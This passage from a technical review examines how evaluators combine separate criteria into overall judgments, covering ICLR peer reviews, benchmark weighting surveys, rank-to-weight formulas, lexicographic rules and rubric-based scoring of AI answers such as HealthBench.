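also adds 0.4 per point on average when the other scores are low and 1.2 when they are high. It gives both papers in the table a 5.0, and it ranks papers as the plain total does, apart from a tie at the very bottom. Under this rule, reviewers would simply add up the scores and then use the top of the rating scale more generously. A weighted sum can thus predict ratings badly and still rank the papers correctly.

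Human reviews from ICLR 2024 slightly favour a real interaction between criteria. With the other two criteria fixed at 2 or at 3, the fitted rating rose in a nearly straight line with each criterion. The rule with products gives straight lines, while the rule based on the total gives steps that grow from 0.4 to 0.8 when the other scores are 2. However, this evidence comes from plots for a different year, with a different rating scale. Comparing papers with balanced and uneven scores but the same total would test this more directly.

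*How do referees integrate evaluation criteria into their overall judgment?* (Hug, 2024) compared a weighted sum with a rule that doesn't let a strength on one criterion offset a weakness on another. It used 474 reviews of grant applications from early-career researchers, each with scores on 13 criteria, to predict which applications referees considered outstanding. A logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, was right in 89% of the 237 test reviews. The rule, which required top scores for both career potential and methods, was right in 85%, or about nine fewer reviews. The regression also scored 85% when it used only those two criteria, so its small advantage seems to come from the extra criteria. These data therefore can't show whether referees let strengths offset weaknesses.

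### How much of the prediction comes from each criterion

A monotone function has no weights to compare, so Kitch and Shah use *Shapley values*, which divide the total improvement in prediction among the criteria. They fit a separate function for every subset of the criteria and measure its error on test reviews. A criterion's Shapley value is the reduction in error from adding it, averaged over all possible orders of adding the criteria.

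Three criteria can be put in six orders. Contribution comes first in two, second in two (once after soundness and once after presentation) and last in two. The errors in this example are invented.

| Criteria already in use | Error before | Error after adding contribution | Reduction | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1/3 |
| Soundness | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| Presentation | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1/6 |
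| Both | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1/3 |

The weighted average of the reductions is 0.83. All three criteria together reduce the error by 1.8, from 3.0 to 1.2, so contribution accounts for 46% of the improvement.

In the real ICLR 2026 reviews, contribution accounted for 47%, followed by soundness, then presentation. Kitch and Shah found similar results for ICLR 2025.

This 47% isn't the weight reviewers put on contribution. If two criteria are closely correlated, they share the credit for what they both predict, even if reviewers care about only one of them. A criterion also gets little credit if nearly all papers score the same on it, even if reviewers would heavily mark down a paper that failed on it.

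### What the 16% estimate assumes

Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of ICLR 2026 decisions would change without commensuration bias, using a simplified model of the conference. They rank papers by mean overall rating and accept the top 29%, which is the real acceptance rate. They then replace each reviewer's overall rating with the one that the fitted function gives for that reviewer's criterion scores, and accept the top 29% again. Because the number of places is fixed, about half of the changes are from acceptance to rejection, so more than a quarter of the accepted papers would be rejected.

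Small changes have large effects because many papers are close to the cutoff. In this model, changing one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one level would reverse the decision on about 30% of papers. The median difference between a reviewer's rating and the function's is 0.8 points, less than half a level, and 1% of reviews differ by more than 3 points.

Some of these differences come from the rating scale, not from how reviewers weigh criteria. If a reviewer's scores imply a rating of 5, the reviewer must choose 4 or 6. If the implied ratings were spread evenly, rounding to the nearest even number would by itself produce an average difference of 0.5 points, compared with the observed average of 0.9. Ties add to the effect. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that about two thirds of papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025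 had four reviews. On the 2026 scale, the mean of four ratings moves in steps of half a point, so many papers share each value near the cutoff. The fitted function gives decimal numbers, which break many of these ties.

Kitch and Shah acknowledge that area chairs, the senior reviewers who make the real decisions, don't apply a strict cutoff. They also note that a reviewer may have good reasons to depart from the community's rule, such as a flaw that none of the three criteria covers. The estimate therefore shows how sensitive decisions are to such differences, not that 16% of them were wrong.

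### Human reviewers and two older AI models

The same method can compare how people and AI systems combine criteria. Kitch and Shah used human reviews of ICLR 2024 papers and reviews generated by two language models from that year, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each source provided nearly 28,000 reviews.

GPT-4o combined the criteria more consistently than people did, with an irreducible error of 0.32 compared with 1.25. This is expected, since a single model wrote all of its reviews, while the human reviews came from many people with different priorities. Surprisingly, Llama was almost as inconsistent as the human reviewers, with an error of 1.14. For the same criterion scores, GPT-4o's fitted rating typically differed from the human fitted rating by about 1 point on a ten-point scale, and Llama's by 2.3 points.

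GPT-4o also used only a narrow range of criterion scores, so for some combinations of ratings that people gave, its fitted value may be just a midpoint the method filled in. Both models are old, and newer ones may combine criteria quite differently.

### Do reviewers score the criteria first?

All these analyses treat the criterion scores as inputs and the overall rating as the result. But a reviewer may decide the overall rating first and then choose criterion scores that justify it. The fitted function would then describe how people fill in forms, and contribution might predict the overall rating best because reviewers fit that score most closely to it.

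Some university lecturers seem to form an overall judgment before they consider separate criteria. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked 12 lecturers to think aloud while grading two assignments each. None reached a grade by combining marks for separate elements. Most formed an overall judgment, and those who consulted written criteria mostly did so afterwards, to refine or justify the grade. One lecturer decided that an essay belonged in the 60s, perhaps even at 70, and only then checked the grid of criteria. The paper also cites an earlier study in which markers made an overall judgment first, then gave each criterion a mark to match. The 12 lecturers were volunteers, mostly in teacher education and the humanities, and did not have to submit a score for each criterion as conference reviewers do.

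A rater's overall opinion can also affect every score. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, authors rated the reviews of their own papers. They rated reviews that recommended acceptance about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for each of understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. If reviewers judge papers in the same way, a high score for soundness may partly reflect enthusiasm for the idea.

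But reviewers don't simply choose every score to match their overall recommendation. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites figures from the computational linguistics conference ACL 2017, where the correlation with the overall recommendation was 0.59 for substance, 0.42 for clarity, 0.08 for originality and 0.01 for soundness. If reviewers had matched every score to their recommendation, the last two correlations should have been much higher. ICLR reviewers' ratings also differ from those implied by their own scores, which shows that they don't choose those scores solely to justify their ratings after the fact.

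Whether reviewers score the criteria before or after reaching a verdict matters little for predicting a rating from a completed form, but it matters for correcting one. If a reviewer lowers the soundness score to justify rejecting a paper, the fitted function will also produce a low rating, and the measured commensuration bias will be too small. Having one person score the criteria and another give the overall rating would prevent this, but it would also bring in their disagreements about the paper. In the MultiPref data, an evaluator's own judgments on the separate qualities predicted that evaluator's overall preference far better than other people's judgments did. This could be because people adjust the separate judgments to fit their verdict, or because they see different strengths in the same answer. Asking some reviewers for the overall rating before the criteria and others after would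 help distinguish these explanations.

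## Web applications, speech and summaries: do people put some qualities above others?

Researchers can also set unequal weights by asking people which qualities matter most, instead of inferring the weights from overall judgments. This is easy, but it assumes that people judge real items by the priorities they state, and the evidence for that is mixed. In a survey about web applications, people disagreed so much that their average weights were nearly equal. Listeners who compared speech clips usually preferred the clip that won more votes across five qualities, all counted equally. In a regression on news summaries, one quality had far more weight than the others, but poor measurements may explain part of the gap.

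### Ranking 24 qualities of a web application

*WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models build web applications from users' requests. It scores each application on 24 metrics, grouped into nine perspectives such as code quality and visual quality. Three of the perspectives are "alignment" scores, which measure whether the functions, appearance and content match the request.

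To weight the metrics, Liu and colleagues ran a survey at a partner company. Participants ranked the nine perspectives by importance, then the metrics within each perspective. The survey drew 899 responses, but the researchers kept only the 141 that took more than two minutes.

They converted the rankings with a Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each position. The published weights fit a version with 8 points for first place, 7 for second and so on down to 0 for last, which makes 36 points per person. The weight of a perspective is then

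weight = points from all participants / (36 × number of participants)

and the weight of a metric is its share within the perspective, calculated in the same way, times the perspective's weight.

| Perspective | Metrics | Weight if all 24 metrics counted equally | Weight from the survey | Weight from designers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional alignment | 1 | 4.2% | 13.8% | 16.7% |
| Content alignment | 1 | 4.2% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
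| Content quality | 4 | 16.7% | 12.1% | 6.9% |
| Code quality | 5 | 20.8% | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Performance | 1 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| Accessibility | 3 | 12.5% | 9.9% | 11.1% |
| Visual alignment | 1 | 4.2% | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| Maintainability | 2 | 8.3% | 9.6% | 5.6% |
| Visual quality | 6 | 25.0% | 9.0% | 20.8% |

The survey weights are all close to one ninth, or 11.1%. The highest, for functional alignment, is only about 1.5 times the lowest, for visual quality. Every participant had to give 22% of their points to one perspective and none to another, so the close averages mean that participants ranked the perspectives in very different orders, not that each participant thought them equally important. Functional alignment ranked fourth on average, and visual quality ranked between fifth and sixth.

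Some of the disagreement is related to people's jobs. Designers gave visual quality more than twice its average weight, while developers gave it 8.6% and cared more about code. But the designers' figures are all multiples of half a point, as they would be if only two designers took part.

Grouping the 24 metrics into nine perspectives changed the weights more than the survey did. If all metrics counted equally, visual quality would have 25% of the total weight because it has six metrics. Weighting the perspectives equally would cut this to 11.1%, and the survey lowered it only a little further. Functional alignment would rise from 4.2% to 11.1% with grouping, and the survey raised it to 13.8%.

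The survey weights also hardly affect the ranking of the 14 AI systems. If each perspective counts for one ninth instead, the published scores still put GPT-5 first and GLM-4.5 second. The systems in third and fourth place become almost equal, and the only other changes are among those in eighth to tenth place, whose scores were already very close.

Liu and colleagues describe the overall score as aligned with human preferences, but they don't report testing whether people prefer the applications that score higher. The participants ranked descriptions of qualities rather than choosing between applications. Human votes on pairs of applications would show whether the survey weights predict choices better than equal weights do.

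### From an order to weights

A ranking doesn't show how much more important the first quality is than the second, so any formula that turns ranks into weights has to add that information. One common choice is *rank-order centroid* weights. For K dimensions, the one in position r gets

wᵣ = (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/K) / K

With four dimensions, the first gets a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or 0.52, and the others get 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06.

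These weights are the average of all the weights that fit the order. If the weights add up to 1 and never increase from one rank to the next, the extreme cases are (1, 0, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Every other set is a mixture of these four, and the rank-order centroid is their average. It is a reasonable choice for someone who knows only the order, although it treats extreme weights such as (1, 0, 0, 0) as being as plausible as equal weights.

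*Rank-reciprocal* weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 instead. *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) derives both formulas as special cases of one method and notes that the gaps between neighbouring weights get smaller down the ranking. In the Borda count, by contrast, the gaps are equal.

| Position | Rank-order centroid | Rank-reciprocal | Borda, 3 to 0 points | Borda, 4 to 1 points |
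|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.10 |

The formula used to turn ranks into weights can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose answer A is one point better than answer B on the most important dimension and one point worse on the other three. Rank-order centroid weights favour A, because they give the top dimension 0.52 of the total weight, which is more than half. Rank-reciprocal weights favour B. With a Borda count from 3 to 0 points, the answers tie, and the lowest dimension gets no weight. Since the same ranking can produce all three results, a researcher who uses ranks should check whether the conclusions hold under other formulas. Asking people to compare criteria in pairs, and to say how much more important one is than the other, avoids part of this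 problem.

### The strict version: a lexicographic rule

A lexicographic rule compares items on the most important quality first and uses the next one only to break ties, so it needs no formula for combining ratings. Goswami, Mitra and Sen note in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) that it allows no trade-offs between qualities.

For three dimensions on a 0–4 scale, weights of 25, 5 and 1 give the same order. They turn each rating vector into a three-digit number in base five, so (3, 4, 4) becomes 75 + 20 + 4 = 99. The 125 possible vectors all get different totals, from 0 to 124, so only identical vectors tie. If the scores are independent and all levels are equally common, the tie rate falls from 11.2% with equal weights to 0.8%.

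The drawback of removing these ties is that the lower dimensions then rarely matter. Under the same assumptions, the first dimension decides 80% of pairs, the second 16% and the third 3%. The weights are 81%, 16% and 3% of the total. Rank-order centroid weights for three dimensions are much less steep, at 61%, 28% and 11%. Someone who says that correctness matters most, then tone, then format, has not necessarily agreed to the steeper weights.

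A small rating error on the top dimension can also outweigh the ratings on all the others. Suppose answers A and B both deserve a 3 for correctness, but A deserves a 4 for both tone and format and B deserves a 0 for both. If the rater mistakenly gives B a 4 for correctness, B wins by 100 to 99. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, A would still win by 14 to 8.

Such errors can be common. Suppose a rater gives the right correctness score 80% of the time and is one point too high or too low 10% of the time each. If two answers are equally correct but one is worse in every other respect, their correctness scores will differ in 34% of cases. In half of those, or 17% of all cases, the rule picks the worse answer, however much worse it is. Real raters disagree at least this much. Even after filtering, HelpSteer2 kept responses for which raters' helpfulness scores differed by up to two points.

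Averaging several raters reduces the errors but makes the rule stricter. The average of three raters moves in steps of a third, which gives 13 possible values from 0 to 4. The equivalent weights become 169, 13 and 1, and a lead of a third of a point on correctness overrides any difference on the other two dimensions. If the scores can take any value, no fixed weights reproduce the rule, because the other dimensions could always offset a small enough lead on the top one.

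Goswami and colleagues agree that the rule is unreasonable mainly when differences are small. They mention a remedy that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1969, which lets the top attribute decide only if the difference on it exceeds a threshold. But this can produce circular preferences. Suppose answers are rated as (correctness, tone), and tone decides unless correctness differs by more than one point. Then (2, 2) beats (3, 1) on tone, and (3, 1) beats (4, 0) on tone, but (4, 0) beats (2, 2) on correctness. No scoring rule can reproduce this circle, because each answer would have to score higher than itself. Tversky found evidence of circular choices between gambles, but later experiments have not clearly confirmed it.

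The strict rule makes more sense when differences on the top attribute are never marginal. Goswami and colleagues give the example of two phone models whose prices differ by $120, which many buyers would consider a real difference. For AI answers, a yes/no criterion such as "contains dangerous medical advice" fits this condition better than a five-point correctness scale. Another option is to apply the rule only at the bottom of the order, as the *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines do with length and complexity.

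### Speech clips: an equal vote is enough

Those guidelines told annotators which qualities to put first, so their choices can't show what order they would have used on their own. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois and Netflix gave listeners no order. Listeners compared two Japanese speech clips with an English reference recording. They first chose the better clip overall, without ties. They then compared the clips on voice similarity, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artifacts such as noise or glitches, with ties allowed.

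Three listeners judged most pairs of clips. For each dimension, the researchers subtracted the votes for clip B from the votes for clip A and divided by the number of listeners. If two listeners preferred A's timing and the third heard no difference, timing contributed 2/3. The researchers then added the five results with equal weights and used the total to predict which clip the majority preferred overall.

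| Rule | Correct on 302 pairs | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight total | 93.0% | 0.209 |
| Separate weights for each dimension's votes and tie rate | 92.1% | 0.228 |

The researchers tested both rules on pairs they hadn't used for fitting. Separate weights didn't help, but the difference in accuracy is only three pairs, which is too small to show that they did harm. This resembles the 1970s results, in which equal weights did well against weights fitted to small samples. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of separate weights, because the second model also had to estimate the effect of tie rates. A model with only five weights would have had less chance to overfit.

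On 293 pairs with Spanish clips, the equal-weight total of the five dimensions matched the majority's overall choice 82.6% of the time. The Spanish listeners also agreed with each other less than the Japanese listeners did. Judging by the counts of unanimous and split votes, a single listener's overall choice matched the majority about 82.5% of the time in Spanish and 86.5% in Japanese. The equal-weight total therefore predicted the majority as well as one listener's overall choice in Spanish, and better in Japanese.

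Huo and colleagues conclude that the five judgments capture most overall choices "without requiring a learned dimension hierarchy". They also say the result doesn't show that the five dimensions cover everything that matters, or that listeners reach their overall choice by adding up the dimensions with equal weights.

The order of the questions makes the second limit a serious concern. Listeners were told to judge each dimension independently, but they chose a winner first and may then have judged the dimensions in its favour. If so, any positive weights would have predicted the overall choice well.

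Ties are another reason the weights may have mattered little. In a separate test set of Japanese clips, the majority verdict on a dimension was a tie 55% of the time on average, ranging from 25% for emotion to 88% for audio artifacts. A typical pair therefore has a winner on only about two of the five dimensions. If the same clip wins both, every set of positive weights picks that clip. Accuracy on pairs where each clip won at least one dimension would test equal weights better, but the researchers don't report it.

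An equal-weight total of votes can also reflect how noticeable each difference was. A large difference in timing is likely to produce three votes for the same side, while a small one may produce one vote and two ties. If a single person chose a winner on each dimension, the total would not contain this information.

### News summaries: a low weight without indifference

Ali, Mollá-Aliod and Naseem (2026), in *Measuring What Matters Beyond Text*, found much larger gaps in importance between qualities for news summaries that combine text with images. They used an existing dataset of 1,562 summaries by nine systems, which people had rated for overall quality. Automatic tools scored each summary's text, the relevance of its images to the text and the diversity of its images. A regression fitted weights to these scores to predict the overall ratings.

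The last column of the table gives Kendall's τ between each score and people's ratings, which is about 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Score | Fitted coefficient | Share of weights, ignoring signs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text quality | 2.77 | 79.3% | 0.369 |
| Image relevance | 0.23 | 6.5% | −0.085 |
| Image diversity | −0.50 | 14.3% | −0.089 |
| All three, fitted weights | | | 0.374 |
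| All three, equal weights | | | 0.041 |

(The main text gives image relevance about 15% and diversity about 6%, but the published coefficients fit the figures above.)

Equal weights did very badly here, which Ali and colleagues take as a sign that people have strongly unequal priorities. But image diversity has a negative coefficient in the regression, so its 14% is a penalty for varied images. The equal-weight total rewards varied images instead, and gives a third of the weight to an image relevance score that hardly tracks people's ratings. Dawes and Wainer recommended equal weights only for predictors that point in the right direction. Dropping the two image scores would have been a simple rule here too, since text quality alone does nearly as well as the full formula.

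The low weights on images may reflect noise in the automatic scores more than people's priorities. A regression gives a quality less weight when its measurement is noisy. Suppose people care equally about text and images, and the two vary independently. Suppose also that 80% of the variance in the text score reflects real text quality, but only 10% of the variance in the image score reflects real image quality. With enough data, the coefficients would be 0.8 and 0.1 times their true values, so text would get 89% of the weight.

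Ali and colleagues combined four text scores into one, with weights of 0.55 for factual consistency, 0.29 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and 0.02 for relevance. The low weight for relevance is more likely due to a poor automatic relevance score than to readers not caring whether a summary covers the important points of an article. That score's agreement with the overall ratings was only 0.04.

The fitting method can also lower weights. Ali and colleagues used ridge regression, which pulls all coefficients towards zero, so they warn that a small coefficient doesn't prove that a quality is unimportant.

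Images may also matter only when the text is accurate. People had rated the same summaries for factual consistency. Of the 335 summaries that scored 3 or less out of 5 on consistency, only two had an overall rating of at least 4, compared with 82% of the 937 that had the top consistency score. Good images can do little for the rating of a summary that invents facts, but they might still affect which of two accurate summaries is rated higher. A single weight for images averages over both cases. Ali and colleagues favour this explanation, and fitting separate weights to the accurate summaries would test it.

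They also asked three crowd workers to rate each of 200 items from the dataset. The average ratings were 4.04 for image relevance, 3.89 for image diversity and 3.90 for text. Ali and colleagues read this as evidence that people value images. The ratings show that people thought the images were good, but someone can rate images a 4 without caring about them. Showing readers the same text with better and worse images would measure how much images matter to them.

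### What people say and what they reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared stated and inferred importance for the same people. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated the importance of several qualities of AI answers from 0 to 100, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 AI models. After each conversation, the participants rated the answer they had liked best on seven of the qualities, and rated how important each had been for their choice.

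| Quality | Importance stated beforehand | Importance as a reason for the choice | Rating of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Well written | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 | 85.1 |
| Shows several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Creative | 69.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

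As in the web survey, the averages imply fairly similar weights. Scaling the first column to add up to 100% would give the top quality a weight of 16% and the bottom one 10%. Participants could rate every quality as important, which a ranking would not allow, and 33 of them gave all seven the same score.

Length was the feature most strongly linked to the participants' ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, allowing for other features and the model that wrote them, and found that an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, so this may partly reflect a dislike of very brief answers. Phrases expressing caution had almost no effect (0.05 points), although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5. Answers with more of these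 phrases did not seem safer to participants, so this result doesn't show that they ignored safety.

Whether people followed their stated priorities depended on how the researchers measured each quality. The researchers first used features of the text. For example, they measured how informative an answer was by its share of numbers and names. Participants who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably reward its text feature more. The average difference was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08.

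The researchers then measured each quality by how other participants had rated the model that wrote the answer. With this measure, stated priorities did matter. Participants whose stated priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher gave 0.93 more points for each standard deviation of that quality. When the researchers paired each priority with a different quality, the average effect was close to zero (−0.06). People seem to follow their priorities to some extent, but the effect is small compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst answers in a conversation.

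Asking people for their reasons after a choice differs from asking them to rate qualities beforehand. The reasons were much more strongly associated with how good the chosen answer seemed on the same quality (0.55) than with measurable features such as length (0.03 after allowing for that impression). When people say they chose an answer because it was helpful, they may mostly be reporting that it seemed helpful. Participants rated "reflects my values" far lower than any other quality beforehand, but it was not far below the others among their reasons, perhaps because 61% of the conversations were about their values or a controversial topic.

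Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for more detail gave it more. How they prioritized the seven qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length. A researcher who wants a weight for length should therefore ask about it directly.

Personal information did little to help predict which answer a particular person would prefer. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and adding people's stated priorities brought no detectable improvement. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model that was also the same for everyone gained 1.11 points.

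People differed in their weights. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. But half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, which is too few to identify who prefers shorter answers. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from each half of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

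## Rubrics for AI answers: do importance weights improve agreement with people?

Different questions need different things from an AI answer, so a single set of stated priorities can fit only some prompts. Many developers instead write a *rubric* for each prompt, a list of yes/no criteria such as "recommends seeing a doctor". A language model, the *verifier*, checks the answer against each criterion, and a program adds up the verdicts. Experts or another model can set the importance of each criterion.

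In the main study of such weights, Yang and colleagues found that weighting by a model's importance judgments improved accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain from more elaborate ways of combining the verdicts, but even their simplest rule used importance weights.

### Points from physicians and labels from a model

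HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the sum of all the positive points available (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*).

In one of their examples, a user asks about a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. The table applies the four criteria to two invented answers. Answer A only says to call for emergency help at once. Answer B recommends fluids and gives a dose of clotting factor, but never mentions emergency help.

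| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | 0 | 7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Score | 25 possible | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If every criterion added or subtracted one point, both answers would score 1 out of 3. The physicians' points break this cancellation tie in favour of emergency help, partly because two of the four criteria cover it.

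Scores can be negative, and evaluators handle this differently. Ravichandran and colleagues' code raises each negative conversation score to zero. This creates ties among the worst answers, because one that is slightly harmful on balance gets the same score as one that is very harmful. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official method as averaging the scores first and then limiting only the average to the range from 0 to 1.

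Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics written by models to train a chatbot on medical and scientific questions. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Each pitfall describes a mistake to avoid, so an answer earns the credit by avoiding it.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. Suppose an answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data and notes how severe the condition is, but recommends the full 780 without a warning. It meets one essential, one important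 and one optional criterion, which earns 2.0 of 5.3 points, or 38%. With equal weights it would earn 3 of 7, or 43%. The importance labels therefore lower the score by only about five percentage points, although the answer recommends about five times the reference dose.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), a training method for questions about images, treats pitfalls as a veto. An answer that falls into one loses its credit for the other criteria and for the final answer, much as it would under a lexicographic rule with pitfalls at the top. The bicarbonate answer would therefore get no credit. One mistaken verdict from the verifier can also wipe out a good answer's score.

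The labels have little effect on most totals. In the medical data, 31% of criteria were essential, 34% important, 22% optional and 13% pitfalls, so the labels mainly cut the optional criteria's share of the weight from 22% to 9%. Rozeboom's formula gives a correlation of about 0.94 between totals with and without the labels, assuming the criteria are uncorrelated and their verdicts vary equally.

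This may be why removing the labels did not lower the score. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a chatbot trained without them scored 38.8% and one trained with them scored 37.2%, even though HealthBench itself weights its criteria unequally. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important criteria were useful. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by showing a model the whole labelled rubric and asking it for one rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighing to the model.

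### Comparing criteria two at a time

Yang and colleagues suspected that models are bad at assigning weights to a whole list of criteria at once. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, has a model judge which of two criteria an answer should lose more credit for failing, or whether they are equal. The model's input includes the prompt and the full rubric but no answers, so every answer to the prompt gets the same weights.

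The researchers ask the model about each pair twice, swapping the order of the criteria, because models often favour whichever option comes first. If the model picks the same criterion both times, the researchers record it as α times as important as the other. Otherwise they record a ratio of 1. Suppose α is 2 and the model ranks correctness above completeness and both above tone. Each row of the table compares one criterion with the others.

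| | Correctness | Completeness | Tone | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Completeness | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Tone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.20 |

The weights are the *principal eigenvector* of this matrix, following a method that the mathematician Thomas Saaty published in 1977. If you multiply each entry in a row by the weight of that column's criterion and add the results, you get the weight of the row's criterion times a constant, λ, that is the same for every row. For correctness, the sum with unrounded weights is 1.507, or 3.05 times the criterion's weight. A criterion therefore gets more weight from being ranked above an important criterion than from being ranked above a minor one.

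No weights fit these comparisons exactly. If correctness is twice as important as completeness, and completeness twice as important as tone, correctness should be four times as important as tone, but the method records every win as 2. Yang and colleagues prove that the weights still rank the criteria in the model's order whenever its judgments don't contradict each other.

Contradictions are a bigger problem. If the model says that correctness beats completeness, completeness beats tone and tone beats correctness, all three get the same weight. To detect this, Yang and colleagues use Saaty's *consistency index*:

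(λ − K) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of criteria. The index is zero if some set of weights fits every comparison. It is 0.03 for the ordered example and 0.25 for the circular one. The researchers divide it by the average index of random matrices of the same size, which makes rubrics of different lengths comparable.

If the result exceeds a threshold, the model is given its earlier judgments and reasons and repeats all the comparisons. The method keeps the new judgments only if they are more consistent. This catches contradictions but not bad priorities, since a model that always put tone first and correctness last would also pass.

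The ratio α can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose the rubric for Yang and colleagues' question about the capital of France has only three criteria: the right city, a heading and a friendly closing. The model ranks the right city first and the other two equal second. With α = 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so an answer with only the right city ties with one that has only the heading and closing. The answer with the right city scores higher only if α is greater than 2.

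The method needs many comparisons. Ten criteria require 90 questions, and a second round doubles that. With GPT-4.1 choosing the weights, the average input per prompt ranged from about 40,000 tokens (pieces of text) on one benchmark to 186,000 on another.

### Results on six benchmarks

Yang and colleagues tested several ways of weighting criteria on pairs of answers with a known preference. They used the same criteria and verdicts each time, so only the weights differed. Experts wrote the criteria for RubricBench. ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, came with its own criteria, and a model wrote the criteria for the other four benchmarks. "Direct" means a model assigned all the weights at once, and "labels" means Gunjal and colleagues' importance labels.

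| Benchmark | Equal | Direct | Labels | Pairwise comparisons | Gain over equal, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.5% | 2.4 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 61.2% | 2.9 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 78.3% | 2.1 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% | 2.9 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise-IF | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 4.2 |

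Compared with equal weights, directly assigned weights gained only 0.2 points on average, labels gained 1.5, and pairwise comparisons gained 2.6. A developer can therefore get more than half the benefit of pairwise comparisons by asking for a few broad levels of importance, which takes far fewer questions.

The gains are small in absolute terms. Judging from the rounded published figures, the method gained about 28 pairs out of 1,147 on RubricBench, but only five out of 169 on ResearchQA and six out of 456 on Chat-Hard. Chance could easily produce a gain of five or six pairs, but it is less likely to explain gains on all six benchmarks.

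Ties complicate the comparison because each one counts as half correct. If equal weights tie on 20% of pairs, and new weights break those ties correctly 62% of the time, accuracy rises by 2.4 points even if no other verdict changes. That gain would still be useful, but it would come mainly from breaking ties, not from correcting wrong verdicts. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs that were tied and untied under equal weights would show the source of the gain.

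The researchers also tuned α and the consistency threshold for each benchmark, and they don't mention using separate data to do so. This probably inflates the results somewhat. The choice of α seems to matter little, since accuracy changed only slightly among the tested values of 2 and above. But on Chat-Hard the method beat the labels by only 0.2 points, which tuning alone could explain.

The choice of verifier had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with four other verifiers, for a total of 30 combinations of verifier and benchmark. Their method beat equal weights in 29 of them, with a median gain of 1.6 points. On RubricBench, the other verifiers gave gains of only 0.4 to 1.3 points, compared with 2.4 in the table.

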